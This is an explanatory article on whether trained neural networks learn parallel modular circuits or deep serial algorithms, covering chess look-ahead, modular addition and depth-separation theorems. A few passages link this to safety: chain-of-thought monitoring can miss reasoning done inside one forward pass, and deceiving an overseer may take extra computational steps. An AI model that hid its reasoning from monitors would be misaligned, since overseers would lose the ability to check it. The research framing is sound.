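# Modularity versus depth in trained neural networks, and why the learned decomposition matters for safety

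## What it means to solve a task in parallel pieces or in a long chain

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output. Engineers choose the function's general form, and a training procedure sets its many adjustable numbers, called weights. Very different weights can give the same outputs, because most tasks can be solved in more than one way. A network may add up the results of many small calculations that run side by side, or it may run one long calculation in which each step depends on the result of the step before. A network's *learned decomposition* is the way it ends up dividing a task into parts, together with the connections between those parts. Researchers in machine learning and AI safety want to know which kind of decomposition ordinary training tends to produce.

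Ordinary training here means gradient descent. It needs a loss, a single number that measures how far the network's outputs on some examples are from the desired ones. The gradient is how much the loss would change if each weight moved slightly. The procedure uses it to shift all the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats with new examples, often millions of times. No step specifies how the network should do the task. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". Their survey covers mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out what a network has learned from its internals.

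### Layers, the residual stream and the limit on serial steps

Networks compute in layers, and each layer takes its input from the ones before it. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, the input is a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and the network keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, for each position. A typical layer has two parts, attention and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). Attention consists of several heads that run in parallel and move information between positions, while the MLP processes the vector at each position separately. Each part adds its output to the vector, and *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running total the residual stream.

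A network with two layers is enough to show what this allows. Write h₀ for the vector that encodes an input token, and f₁ and f₂ for whatever the two layers add. The final vector is

h₂ = h₀ + f₁(h₀) + f₂(h₀ + f₁(h₀))

This sum looks like a set of parallel contributions, but the first layer's output is also part of the input to f₂ in the last term. The two layers form a chain if f₂ depends on that part of its input, and are parallel circuits if f₂ ignores it. The same wiring permits both, so which one a network has depends on its trained weights. Elhage and colleagues illustrated this with small transformers that have attention layers and no MLPs, by multiplying the layers out into a sum of end-to-end paths. With one layer, each path runs through at most one head, and the model amounts to a table of which token tends to follow which, adjusted by single earlier tokens. With two layers, some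 paths run through one head and then another, which makes two-step circuits possible.

A forward pass is one run of the network from input to next token. Within it, information only moves upward through the layers, so a step that depends on another step's result has to happen further up. GPT-3 has 96 layers, which gives it 96 sequential steps, or 192 if attention and MLP count separately. Widening a network lets it do more at once in each step but doesn't add steps.

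"Layer" is a loose unit, since one layer contains several operations. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) therefore measure serial depth by counting elementary operations along the longest path through the calculation. Adding four numbers takes two steps, because two pairs can be added at the same time and then their sums combined, and adding n numbers takes about log₂ n. A toy network with one input, two hidden layers of four units and one output takes 2 + 4 + 3 = 9 steps. For Google's Gemma 3 27B, they get an upper bound of 11,662 steps at the longest input the model accepts. Doubling the length of the input adds only 20 steps, so a longer prompt gives the model much more to work on but almost no extra serial depth.

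Models usually get past the cap with chain of thought, intermediate reasoning that they write out as text before the answer. Each written token is fed back into the network as input, so the first layer of the next pass can use a result from the top layer. Another way is to run some layers more than once within a pass, a technique called recurrent depth. Kahn (2026) reported in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?* that OpenAI uses it in part of its Astra model. OpenAI's chief scientist has responded that the depth of computation in the company's current frontier models is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, as quoted in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026).

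The tools people use to oversee AI systems depend on how a model divides up its work. To inspect or remove one ability, they need it to be separable from the rest. Monitoring a model through its written reasoning works only if the important steps appear in the writing, and a model that can do long serial work inside one forward pass has less need to write them down. Pachocki and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, expect models to become harder to monitor in this way as they scale.

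### One chess position, two routes to the same move

Chess illustrates the contrast. In one puzzle, White's only winning move is knight to g6. Black must take the knight with a pawn, and White then gives checkmate with a rook on h4.

A player could find the knight move by rules of thumb, such as considering checks, targeting a hemmed-in king, and valuing a rook near an open file. Each rule applies to the board as it stands and adds to the score of certain moves, without depending on another rule's result. A player could also look ahead: knight to g6, pawn takes, rook to h4, mate, so play the knight. Here the last judgement depends on the earlier ones. The two methods may nearly always agree on familiar kinds of positions. But if a black piece could capture on h4, looking ahead would immediately give a new answer, while the rules would still favor the sacrifice unless one of them happened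 to cover that guard.

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, used small changes of this sort to study the chess engine Leela Chess Zero. They examined only its move-choosing network, a 15-layer transformer that handles each of the 64 squares much as a language model handles a token. This network has a rating above 2600 on the website Lichess with a single forward pass per move. They altered one detail of each puzzle, picking changes that shifted Leela's choice a lot and a weaker network's choice very little.

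Their main tool was *activation patching*, which copies an internal state from the run on the altered board into the run on the original and measures how much the output changes. Patching most squares had little effect, but patching the landing square of the move after next (h4 in the example) had a large one. In layer 10, it cut the log odds of the right move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most influential of the 61 unrelated squares cut them by an average of 0.55. They also used *ablation*, which blanks a component to see what changes. One of about 1.5 million attention weights links the landing square of that later move to the landing square of the immediate one. Setting it to zero cut the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles.

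This is good evidence of a serial step, though Jenner and colleagues note a limit. They kept only the 22,500 of 900,000 puzzles that Leela solved and the weaker network failed, and they do not claim that Leela looks ahead everywhere. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found traces of positions up to seven moves ahead, but with large differences between positions.

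A third tool, the *logit lens*, applies the network's output stage to intermediate layers to get a provisional answer at each depth. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) adapted it to Leela in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*. On a similar puzzle, the early layers favour greedy captures, layer 9 favours checks, layer 12 favours a quiet rook move, and the correct knight sacrifice ranks first only at the end. They also collected 8,648 positions in which the right move led at some middle layer but lost to a safer one in the final output, although the look-ahead machinery was still working. So Leela seems to contain both kinds of method, and they can favour different moves. The question of whether a network uses rules of thumb or an algorithm may have no single answer, even for one position.

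### Separable parts and ordered parts

A *circuit* is a subset of a network's components that together carry out one identifiable computation. Barez and colleagues define it as a piece of the network's computational graph, with components or features as the nodes and flows of information as the edges. The standard for a *module* is stricter. It must do one job, and an engineer must be able to remove or change it with little effect on the other jobs. Researchers can measure this separation from the connection weights or from the effects of damage. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) uses the weights, defining a module's isolation as its internal connection weight divided by the sum of its internal and external connection weights, so that a module with no outside connections scores 1. Neuroscientists use damage, looking for a double dissociation, in which damage to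 one part impairs the first job but not the second, and damage to another part does the reverse.

Modularity is about whether the parts of a computation can be separated, and depth is about whether they must run in order. A computation can be modular or not and deep or not, in all four combinations, but the two properties are often discussed together. In *The Low-Hanging Fruit Prior and sloped valleys in the loss landscape*, Vaintrob and Panickssery (2023) expect networks to prefer "modularity and parallelism over depth", as if modularity and parallelism were the same thing.

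Vaintrob and Panickssery's own experiment is a clear example of a *modular and parallel* solution. They made images in which a handwritten digit and a background pattern both indicated the same label from 0 to 9, so either was enough to classify the image. The network learned a separate module for each clue and added the results at the output.

Long addition by hand is *modular and deep*. Each column adds its own digits and passes one carry to the next, so you could change the method used in any column without changing the rest. But in 999 + 1, the leftmost column can't be finished until all the others are. Transformers learn small chains of this type. In the induction circuit that Elhage and colleagues describe, one head tags each token with the token before it, and a head in a later layer uses the tags to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came next. This circuit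 needs at least two attention layers.

A network can be *parallel and tangled*. Suppose a single hidden layer of three units feeds two outputs, a digit label and a pattern label, and each output needs all three units' values. The units run at the same time, so the layer is fully parallel, but disabling the units that the digit label needs would also break the pattern label. A cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256 is *deep and tangled*. It scrambles data over 64 rounds, each of which needs the previous round's output, and after a few rounds no region of the state depends on only one part of the input.

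Two computations can be separable even when the same neurons take part in both. If one neuron holds a + b and another holds a − b, deleting either neuron spoils both quantities, yet half the sum of the two neurons is exactly a. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) found something similar in networks trained on eleven small cognitive tasks. In one type of network, most neurons served both of two tasks that had no computation in common, and removing the neurons most tied to one task gave a dissociation score of 0.00. Rotating the axes and then removing directions instead of neurons raised the score to 0.37, and a more flexible linear change of axes raised it to 0.47, so the tasks were partly separable, but not by removing individual neurons. Networks whose neurons did specialize scored between 0.59 and 0.73.

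None of these scores measures depth. To test whether two parts form a chain, an experimenter has to block the first part's output from reaching the second and check whether the second still performs its function.

### What a network can represent, what training finds and what the architecture forces

A network might lack a serial algorithm for quite different reasons, and a good deal of confusion comes from running them together.

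Some tasks may be beyond a network of fixed depth, whatever its weights. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with Sudoku. In an easy puzzle many blanks can be filled in independently, in parallel, while in a hard one each blank depends on the others. The theory covers networks with a fixed number of layers, fixed numerical precision and a width that grows only moderately with the input. In one pass, transformers of this sort can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, which simple logic circuits of constant depth can solve. Most complexity theorists believe that many practical problems lie outside this class. Chain of thought extends what these transformers can do. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves that with T written steps such a transformer can solve any problem that a logic circuit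 with T gates can solve.

These limits apply to the worst case, and Liu and colleagues grant that a parallel method may handle most instances that come up in practice, or give a good enough approximate answer. The limits also depend on size, since a lookup table can make any function shallow if the table is allowed to grow exponentially with the length of the input. And a task that looks serial may also have a parallel solution. For example, checking whether a string of 1,024 bits contains an odd number of ones takes 1,024 steps if the bits are read in order, but only ten rounds if they are combined in pairs, then the results are combined in pairs, and so on. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) notes that transformers commonly develop shortcuts of this general kind.

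Even where suitable weights exist, gradient descent may never find them. It starts from random weights and makes small improvements, so it gets little signal toward a long algorithm that lowers the loss only once every step works. Researchers disagree about whether this biases training toward parallel circuits, and theorems about what transformers can represent cannot settle the question.

Other features come from the architecture, regardless of training. Heads in the same layer cannot use each other's output. Every transformer's final vector is a sum of contributions from its layers, so finding such a sum in a trained model is no evidence that training produced a parallel solution. The architecture's divisions are also a poor guide to the learned ones. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) states in a heading that "networks do not naturally decompose into architectural components".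 One learned circuit may spread over several heads and layers, and one head may serve several circuits.

A shallow transformer may lose track of a ball under a long series of cup swaps. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers* reports that writing out intermediate steps dramatically improves performance on a task of this type, the composition of permutations, especially in models with few layers. This is consistent with a network that has too few layers, but also with one that has enough layers and never learned to use them. If someone could set the same network's weights by hand so that it followed the swaps in one pass, the failure would be due to training.

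## The argument that greedy training finds many small circuits

Gradient descent is greedy because it takes the steps that reduce the loss fastest now, regardless of what they make possible later. For this reason, Vaintrob and Panickssery, in *The Low-Hanging Fruit Prior and sloped valleys in the loss landscape*, expect training to produce combinations of shallow circuits and rules of thumb, even when a simpler algorithm that can't be learned in pieces would do the whole task.

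Proponents state the argument as a claim about priors. A prior here is a tendency to end up with some solutions rather than others when several fit the training data. A *simplicity prior* favours the solution with the shortest total description. In the classic version, due to the mathematician Ray Solomonoff, every extra bit of length halves the probability assigned to a program. People who think neural networks have such a prior usually argue that a simple solution leaves many weights free to vary without raising the loss, so it fills a larger region of weight space and training is more likely to end up there.

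A *speed prior* favours programs that take few computational steps. If only serial steps count, it is a depth prior, which favours shallow programs even if they are wide. Safety researchers are interested in speed priors partly because deceiving an overseer may take extra steps.

Under the *low-hanging fruit prior*, a network tends to learn, at each point in training, whichever circuit most easily lowers the loss given the circuits it already has. The prior therefore depends on the path training takes, whereas simplicity and speed are properties of the finished solution. Vaintrob and Panickssery give no formula for it and say the basic idea isn't new, but they complain that people in AI safety underrate how much it differs from a simplicity prior.

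### Ten plus ten against fifteen

The main example compares two solutions that reach the same loss. One consists of two circuits, each of which lowers the loss by itself once its 10 parameters are right. The other is a single algorithm that needs only 15 parameters in total but doesn't lower the loss until all 15 are right.

Suppose every parameter is one bit and training is replaced with blind guessing. A 10-bit circuit takes about 2¹⁰ = 1,024 guesses. When the loss falls, the circuit must be right, so its bits can stay fixed while guessing moves on to the other circuit. The pair therefore takes about 2,048 guesses, while the 15-bit algorithm takes about 2¹⁵ = 32,768, or 16 times as many. Under a simplicity prior, however, the total number of bits matters, so the 15-bit algorithm is 2⁵ = 32 times as probable as the 20-bit pair.

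The break-even point follows directly. If there are n circuits of k bits each, guessing them one at a time costs n × 2ᵏ, and guessing an indivisible algorithm of m bits costs 2ᵐ. The costs are equal when

m = k + log₂ n

For two 10-bit circuits, the break-even point under greedy training is 11 bits, so the single algorithm is favored only if it is barely larger than one of the small circuits. Under a simplicity prior, the break-even point is the circuits' combined size, nk, which is 20 bits. The two priors therefore give different results for every indivisible algorithm of 12 to 19 bits. With eight 10-bit circuits, the break-even points are 13 bits under greedy training and 80 bits under the simplicity prior.

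Two more cases show where the advantage comes from.

| Solution | Total bits | Guesses needed |
|---|---|---|
| Two 10-bit circuits, each lowering the loss alone | 20 | 2,048 |
| Two 10-bit circuits, with no gain until both are right | 20 | 1,048,576 |
| One indivisible 15-bit algorithm | 15 | 32,768 |
| A 15-bit chain of three 5-bit steps, each lowering the loss when added | 15 | 96 |

All of the advantage comes from *partial credit*, the fall in loss that a network gets from learning one part of a solution before the rest. Without it, the two circuits are 32 times as hard to guess as the single algorithm. A serial chain that earns partial credit is easier to find than anything else in the table. So the calculation supports a preference for solutions that can be learned one part at a time, whether they are parallel or serial. Parallel solutions often can be, because no circuit needs another's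 output, while the early steps of a chain may not reduce the loss until the last step exists.

Vaintrob and Panickssery concede that training could produce a highly sequential algorithm. Once a network has enough useful parallel circuits, they write, new circuits can use the outputs of the old ones, and this process could repeat. They don't treat the prior as a limit on what networks can do.

Gradient descent is also much better than guessing. It gets a separate signal for every weight, so the training required to learn a circuit need not grow exponentially with the circuit's size. Guessing is a fair comparison mainly where the gradient carries little information until most of a circuit is in place. A standard example is *sparse parity*, in which the network must report whether a few relevant bits, hidden among many irrelevant ones, contain an odd number of ones, and all but one of the relevant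 bits together give no information about the answer.

Gradient descent also moves all the weights at once, so two circuits can grow side by side. A wide network starts with many random fragments, some of them close to something useful, so training in effect makes many guesses in parallel. The number of parameters is also only a crude measure of how difficult a circuit is to find. Vaintrob and Panickssery acknowledge that the shape of the loss around a solution matters too. The factor of 16 illustrates that greedy training favors small circuits, but it isn't an estimate for real networks.

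### Two clues in one image

If training keeps adding whatever circuits are easy to learn, a network with two ways to do a task should learn both, provided they are about equally hard. Vaintrob and Panickssery tested this with the digit-and-pattern images described earlier. They matched memorizing the 4×4 patterns and recognizing the digits so that each had an effective dimension (roughly, the number of parameters that matter) on the order of 100. The network learned both at comparable rates.

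They then looked for directions in which they could shift the trained weights to keep one circuit and disable the other. Moving in the "digit" direction barely changed the loss on the digit clue but made the loss on the pattern clue high. The loss with both clues present also rose, though it stayed about ten times lower than the loss on the pattern clue. This rise surprised them because either clue was supposed to be enough, so they had expected to find a direction that disabled one circuit without raising the loss with both clues present.

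A toy calculation explains the result. Suppose each circuit classifies 90% of the images correctly with near certainty and guesses uniformly among the ten labels on the rest, for an accuracy of 91%. Its average loss is 0.1 × ln 10 ≈ 0.23. If the two circuits fail independently, both guess on only 1% of the images, and the combined loss is 0.01 × ln 10 ≈ 0.023. A network with one circuit can therefore still remove nine-tenths of its remaining loss by learning the other, but the absolute gain is smaller. Random guessing has a loss of about 2.30, so the first circuit lowers the loss by 2.07 and the second by only 0.21.

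Farther from the final weights, Vaintrob and Panickssery found valleys in the loss that they call sloped canyons. In each valley, one circuit works alone, and the valley slopes down toward the point where both circuits work. Because of this slope, training can learn one circuit and then continue to the other, whereas in a flat valley it could stop after the first.

The experiment is good evidence that networks learn redundant circuits, but weak evidence about depth, because the task had no deep solution that the network could have learned instead of the two shallow ones.

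### Clocks and pizzas

Their other test was modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, so 8 + 6 = 2. Small networks solve it with circuits that researchers can describe exactly. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to add numbers modulo 59 and found that the transformers used two main methods.

Both methods begin by placing the 59 numbers around a circle. The number a sits at the point (cos wa, sin wa), where w = 2πk/59 and the whole number k, the frequency, sets how far apart neighbouring numbers are. In the *Clock* method, the network adds the angles of the two inputs, which requires multiplying their coordinates. It then gives each possible answer c the score

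cos(w(a + b − c))

which is highest when c is correct. In the *Pizza* method, the network takes the midpoint of the two input points and works out which slice of the disc it falls in. This needs only an absolute value, which ordinary neurons compute easily, and the score becomes

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor is a weakness because it is close to zero when the inputs are on nearly opposite sides of the circle, and then every answer gets about the same score. On a 12-hour dial, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10.

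Attention can multiply, so its strength largely determined which method the network learned. When Zhong and colleagues increased it from none to full, the networks switched sharply from Pizza to Clock. Wider networks needed stronger attention to switch. This fits the idea that a network learns whichever method its architecture makes easy to implement.

A Pizza network makes up for the weakness by running several copies at different frequencies. When Zhong and colleagues left such a network with only one of its circles, it got 32.8% of the sums right, compared with 91.4% with three. They also found that each circle had a partner with twice the frequency, which places inputs that were opposite each other on the first circle next to each other. The three partners alone reached only 16.7% accuracy and barely affected the final answers. Zhong and colleagues conjecture that the partners form early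 to cover the gaps, and that weight decay, a penalty on large weights, later shrinks them.

Vaintrob and Panickssery watched circuits form in their own modular addition network. As they had expected, the circuits appeared in sequence, but often two or three appeared together. If greedy search found each circuit independently, the circuits would appear at random times and rarely close together. Vaintrob and Panickssery did no statistical analysis of the timing and offer no firm explanation. One possibility, suggested by the partner circuits in Zhong and colleagues' work, is that a new circuit with a specific gap raises the reward for the circuit that fills it.

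A more serious difficulty is that greedy training may not be needed to explain the parallel circuits. With a single frequency, the correct answer modulo 59 scores 1 and the closest wrong one scores cos(2π/59) ≈ 0.994, so the margin is tiny. Adding frequencies helps because a wrong answer that scores close to 1 at one frequency usually scores much lower at another. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, prove a bound on how many frequencies are enough. By their formula, four randomly chosen frequencies give at least an even chance that the right answer modulo 59 leads every wrong one by more than 0.4. Modulo 590, five are enough for the same lead. The number of frequencies in their trained networks also grew logarithmically with the modulus. Networks with one frequency exist, but training rarely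 finds them. Even a search that compared all the solutions at once would choose several frequencies here, because they lower the loss.

Depth also affects how many frequencies a network learns. McCracken and colleagues report that networks with one hidden layer and no trainable embedding learn every available frequency, about half the modulus. Networks with another layer or a trainable embedding learn far fewer. Zhong and colleagues' deeper networks were also harder to interpret. By their criterion, 34% of one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in circles, but only 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers did. Zhong and colleagues leave most of the non-circular methods unexplained, so the account of parallel circles is based mainly on very shallow networks.

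In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a network with 512 neurons and found that each neuron settles on a single frequency. They prove, for a simplified version, that the frequencies in each neuron compete, and the winner is the one that starts out strongest and best aligned between the neuron's input and output weights, because it grows exponentially faster than the others. This competition is greedy, but it runs in all the neurons at once, so it doesn't pick up circuits one at a time. Across the network, all 11 possible frequencies survived, and the neurons' noisy signals combined like a majority vote.

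The optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, also affects how much of a network a circuit occupies. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, trained networks on modular addition from the same starting weights and data. With the common optimizer Adam, the computation was spread over the equivalent of 154 of 256 neurons. When they equalized the size of the learning signal each neuron received, that number rose to 254. The networks learned the same algorithm in both cases, and test accuracy fell only slightly, from 99.8% to 97.6%. The concentrated networks adapted about twice as fast to subtraction, largely by using their idle neurons, while the spread-out ones were more robust to random damage. The size of a circuit is therefore poor evidence about which algorithms gradient training tends to find.

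### The order in which skills are learned

The low-hanging fruit picture implies that networks learn easier circuits before harder ones, and researchers have started to measure this order. In *Physics of Skill Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on two unrelated sparse parity tasks, one ten times as common in the data as the other. The network made rapid progress on the rare task only after it had finished learning the common one, which they call the Domino effect. Yet the rare task took only about twice as long to learn as the common one, although its weaker gradient would suggest ten times as long.

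They trace this to the optimizer, using a simplified model in which two skills share the same weights. Under plain gradient descent, the two gradients add, and a skill that is ten times rarer takes about ten times as long to learn. SignGD, a relative of Adam, uses only the sign of each component of the gradient. As long as the common skill has the larger gradient, it determines almost every sign, and the rare skill makes no progress. Once the network has learned the common skill, the rare one gets full-size steps. Adam's behavior falls between the two. Some one-at-a-time learning therefore happens because large gradients override small ones, and it would happen even if both skills were equally easy.

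In another experiment, which bears more directly on depth, Liu and colleagues trained a network to compute the parity of bits 1 and 2, the parity of bits 3 and 4, and the parity of all four. The network began to learn the four-bit parity right after it had mastered the two smaller ones. When they replaced the four-bit task with the parity of bits 5 to 8, which shares no bits with the others, learning took much longer. Training on the two smaller tasks had evidently made the four-bit parity easier to learn.

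A network can learn the small parities before the large one without computing the large one from them. The experiment used a two-layer network, which usually means one hidden layer. In such a network the small parities appear only at the output, so the four-bit parity can't use them as inputs. The tasks could still share hidden neurons, which would explain the speed-up without one parity being computed from another.

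The same caution applies to language models. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tracked 91 simple tasks through the training of models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters. Some tasks were chains of others, such as turning "run" into "running" and then into "RUNNING". The models reached a fixed accuracy on the tasks in very similar orders, with an average rank correlation of 0.81. In 54 of 76 cases, the chained task emerged no earlier than either component. In 19 it emerged before one of them, and in 3 before both.

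We would expect roughly this if models build new skills on old ones, but chained tasks would tend to come later however the model computes them. If a model gets each of two steps right 80% of the time, and the errors are independent, it gets the whole chain right only 64% of the time, so it reaches 80% accuracy on the chain later than on the steps.

### Deep learning as a search for short programs

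Many interpretability researchers hold the opposing view that deep learning works because training is in effect a search for short programs built out of simple parts. Modular addition is one of the main examples for this view too. A network trained on only some of the number pairs usually memorizes their answers first. Much later, it replaces the memorized answers with the circle method, even though its loss on the training pairs was already close to zero.

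The image classifier InceptionV1 is another example. Its neuron for cars takes input from neurons for wheels, windows and car bodies, which build on neurons for curves and edges. Neurons for many other objects reuse the same edge neurons. This reuse keeps the total description short and makes the computation deep.

Both examples are compatible with greedy learning. Weight decay penalizes large weights even when the network's answers are perfect, so shrinking the weights that store memorized answers can still lower the total loss, which includes the penalty. An edge detector is of some use for predicting almost any label before a wheel detector exists, so each stage of the vision model could have reduced the loss when it was learned.

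The views differ on algorithms that are short but useless until complete, which a strong simplicity prior would favour and greedy search would mostly miss. It is hard to explain on the program-search view how training would find them, because the number of possible programs grows exponentially with their length and gradient descent uses only the local slope. Supporters of the view have suggested that simple programs lie on downhill paths to more complex ones, so training can build up long programs gradually. Vaintrob and Panickssery concede something very similar about stacking circuits.

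Whether the result is compact is still disputed. The Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues analyzed is a mixed case. Each of its circles implements a short rule that also works for pairs of numbers outside the training data, but the network needs several circles to correct one another's errors, and it still contains the faint partners that it no longer uses.

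## What theorems say about learning deep functions by gradient descent

A *depth separation* is a proof that a deep network of modest size can compute a particular function, while any shallow network needs exponentially many units. Researchers have proved many depth separations since 2016. These proofs don't show that gradient descent finds the right weights, and for one of the best-known examples it provably doesn't. In the theorems that address learning, whether gradient descent succeeds mostly depends on whether getting part of the function right already lowers the loss.

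### Stripes that only a deep network can draw

The best-known example is Matus Telgarsky's triangle function. A single layer turns a number x between 0 and 1 into 2x if x is at most ½, and into 2 − 2x otherwise, so its graph is one triangle. The layer folds the interval in half and stretches it back to full length, and it needs only two ReLU units (units that output their input if it is positive and zero if it isn't). Passing the result through a second copy of the layer gives two triangles, a third copy gives four, and n copies give a zigzag with 2ⁿ straight pieces.

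A shallow network needs many units per layer to produce those pieces. With one input, a ReLU network with k layers of p units has at most about (2p)ᵏ straight pieces. After 40 folds, the triangle function has about 1.1 trillion pieces, while a three-layer network with 100 units per layer has at most about 8 million. Telgarsky proved that networks with about the cube root of n layers must be exponentially wide to approximate the function.

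Malach, Yehudai and colleagues (2021) turned this into a classification task in *The Connection Between Approximation, Depth Separation and Learnability in Neural Networks*. They divided the interval into 2ⁿ equal stripes with labels alternating between +1 and −1. A network with n layers can represent the stripes exactly, but they proved that gradient descent on such a network makes essentially no progress from a standard random initialization.

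### Why the gradient vanishes

The theorem uses a very low standard of success. Its loss is the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − yŷ), where y is the correct label and ŷ is the network's output. A network that outputs zero for every input has a loss of 1. A class of networks *weakly approximates* a sequence of targets, indexed by n, if it can reach a loss of 1 − 1/p(n) for some polynomial p. If p(n) = n² and n = 100, a loss of 0.9999 is low enough.

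The theorem is that if no three-layer network can weakly approximate the target, gradient descent on a deep network can't learn it either, even if the deep network could represent it perfectly. More exactly, suppose that no three-layer network up to a certain width gets its loss below 1 − 1/α, where α grows faster than any polynomial in n. Then T steps of gradient descent on a network with N weights lower the loss by at most a constant times

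T² √N / α

If T and N grow only polynomially, this goes to zero. Malach and colleagues conclude that essentially no function is both efficiently learnable and "truly deep".

As long as the network's outputs stay between −1 and 1, the gradient for a weight is, up to sign, the average over all inputs of the label times that weight's influence on the output. The gradient can therefore be sizeable only if this influence correlates with the label. Near a standard random start, the influence varies smoothly with the input, so a wide enough three-layer network can closely approximate it. If the correlation were sizeable, that three-layer network would also correlate with the label and so weakly approximate the target, which is impossible by assumption. Every gradient is therefore tiny, the weights hardly move, and the same argument applies at the next step.

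In the stripes example, neighbouring stripes have opposite labels, but a smooth influence has almost the same value on both, so their contributions nearly cancel. If the influence changes at a rate of at most L, its correlation with the labels is at most L/2ⁿ⁺¹. For n = 40, that is less than L × 5 × 10⁻¹³. An engineer could in principle rescale such small gradients, but Malach and colleagues point out that they are practically zero at a computer's finite precision.

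The scope of this result depends heavily on its assumptions. "Shallow" here means three layers with a width of up to 2d × αᵈ, where d is the number of input coordinates. With α = 1,000 and d = 10, that is 2 × 10³¹ units. The theorem may not cover a function even if every shallow network that anyone will ever build fails on it, because a network of that size might still do slightly better than chance.

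The theorem also assumes that d is fixed and that inputs are drawn uniformly from a cube, so the target can get harder only by varying more sharply. Malach and colleagues acknowledge that this steepness causes the failure. Long chains of reasoning need not involve such steep functions.

Finally, the gradient is an exact average over all possible inputs, whereas practical training estimates it from small random batches. Earlier work showed that a suitable network trained on one example at a time can imitate any efficient learning algorithm, so proving a similar impossibility result for such training would require unproved assumptions of the kind used in cryptography.

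Even within its assumptions, the theorem gives only a necessary condition. Malach and colleagues prove a condition that is both necessary and sufficient for *statistical query* algorithms, which see approximate averages over the data but never individual examples. Such an algorithm can efficiently do slightly better than chance on a family of targets if and only if linear combinations of some fixed list of polynomially many features can too. These algorithms therefore can't efficiently learn the parity of an unknown subset of the input bits. Parity is hard for them because a guess at the subset that is only partly right predicts no better than chance. It doesn't require a deep network, since a network with one hidden layer and polynomial width can compute any parity.

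### The same fractal, coarse and fine

The 2021 theorem partly confirms a conjecture from *Is Deeper Better only when Shallow is Good?* (Malach and Shalev-Shwartz, 2019), which studies fractals such as the Cantor set. For the Cantor set, the first round of construction removes the middle third of an interval, and each later round removes the middle third of every remaining piece. After n rounds, points in the remaining pieces are positive examples and points in the gaps are negative ones. A deep network can undo the cuts round by round, because each block of layers can fold the pieces on top of one another.

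The location of the negative examples does not affect whether this network exists, but it greatly affects training. If they are spread over gaps of all sizes, a shallow network can classify many of them correctly by finding the big gaps. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz prove that if they all lie in the smallest gaps, and the fractal has enough rounds relative to the size of the network, then with high probability the exact gradient is zero at the start of training.

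They also trained all the layers together with Adam, on 50,000 examples from a two-dimensional Cantor set built in five rounds. When the negative examples were spread evenly over the rounds, wide five-layer networks reached almost zero error, and deeper networks did better than shallower ones. As the negative examples moved into the finer gaps, the accuracy of the best five-layer networks fell drastically. On a triangular fractal, however, wide enough networks did equally well on coarse and fine data. In these small experiments on artificial data, ordinary training benefited from depth when there was coarse structure to learn first.

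### A deep function that rewards every layer

A positive theorem requires a function that shallow networks can start to learn but can't finish learning. Ren, Wang and Lee (2026) found a family of such functions in *Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks*. The inputs are strings of d signs, each +1 or −1, with all strings equally likely. Any function of such a string is a weighted sum of products of its signs, such as x₁x₂ or x₃x₅x₈. Different products are uncorrelated and each has a mean square of 1, so the squared weights add up to the function's mean square, called its squared norm. When a learner finds a product, the mean squared error therefore falls by exactly the square of that product's weight.

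Their main example is the *deep quadratic function*. For d = 8 it is

f = (1/√3) × [ ½(x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ + x₅x₆ + x₇x₈) + (1/√2)(x₁x₂x₃x₄ + x₅x₆x₇x₈) + x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆x₇x₈ ]

There are four pairs, each with a squared weight of 1/12; two products of four inputs, each with 1/6; and one product of all eight inputs, with 1/3.

| Products | Number | Weight of each | Share of squared norm | Error once learned |
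|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 4 | 0.29 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Fours | 2 | 0.41 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| All eight | 1 | 0.58 | 1/3 | 0 |

A network can multiply inputs together in a chain of three layers. The first multiplies the inputs in pairs, the second multiplies those products in pairs, and the third multiplies the results together. Each layer depends on the one before, and each removes a third of the original error as soon as it works.

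Without the first two groups, only the last product remains, which is the parity of eight bits written with signs instead of zeros and ones. The same three rounds of multiplication compute it, but no product of fewer bits correlates with the answer, so a network that has learned the products of all four pairs has the same error as one that has learned nothing.

With eight inputs, a learner could test all 256 products. With 64 inputs there are about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, so a learner that doesn't already know which inputs matter needs some guidance. The deep quadratic function provides it. Greedy learning does far better on this function than on the bare parity, although a simplicity prior would favour the parity because its formula has one product instead of seven.

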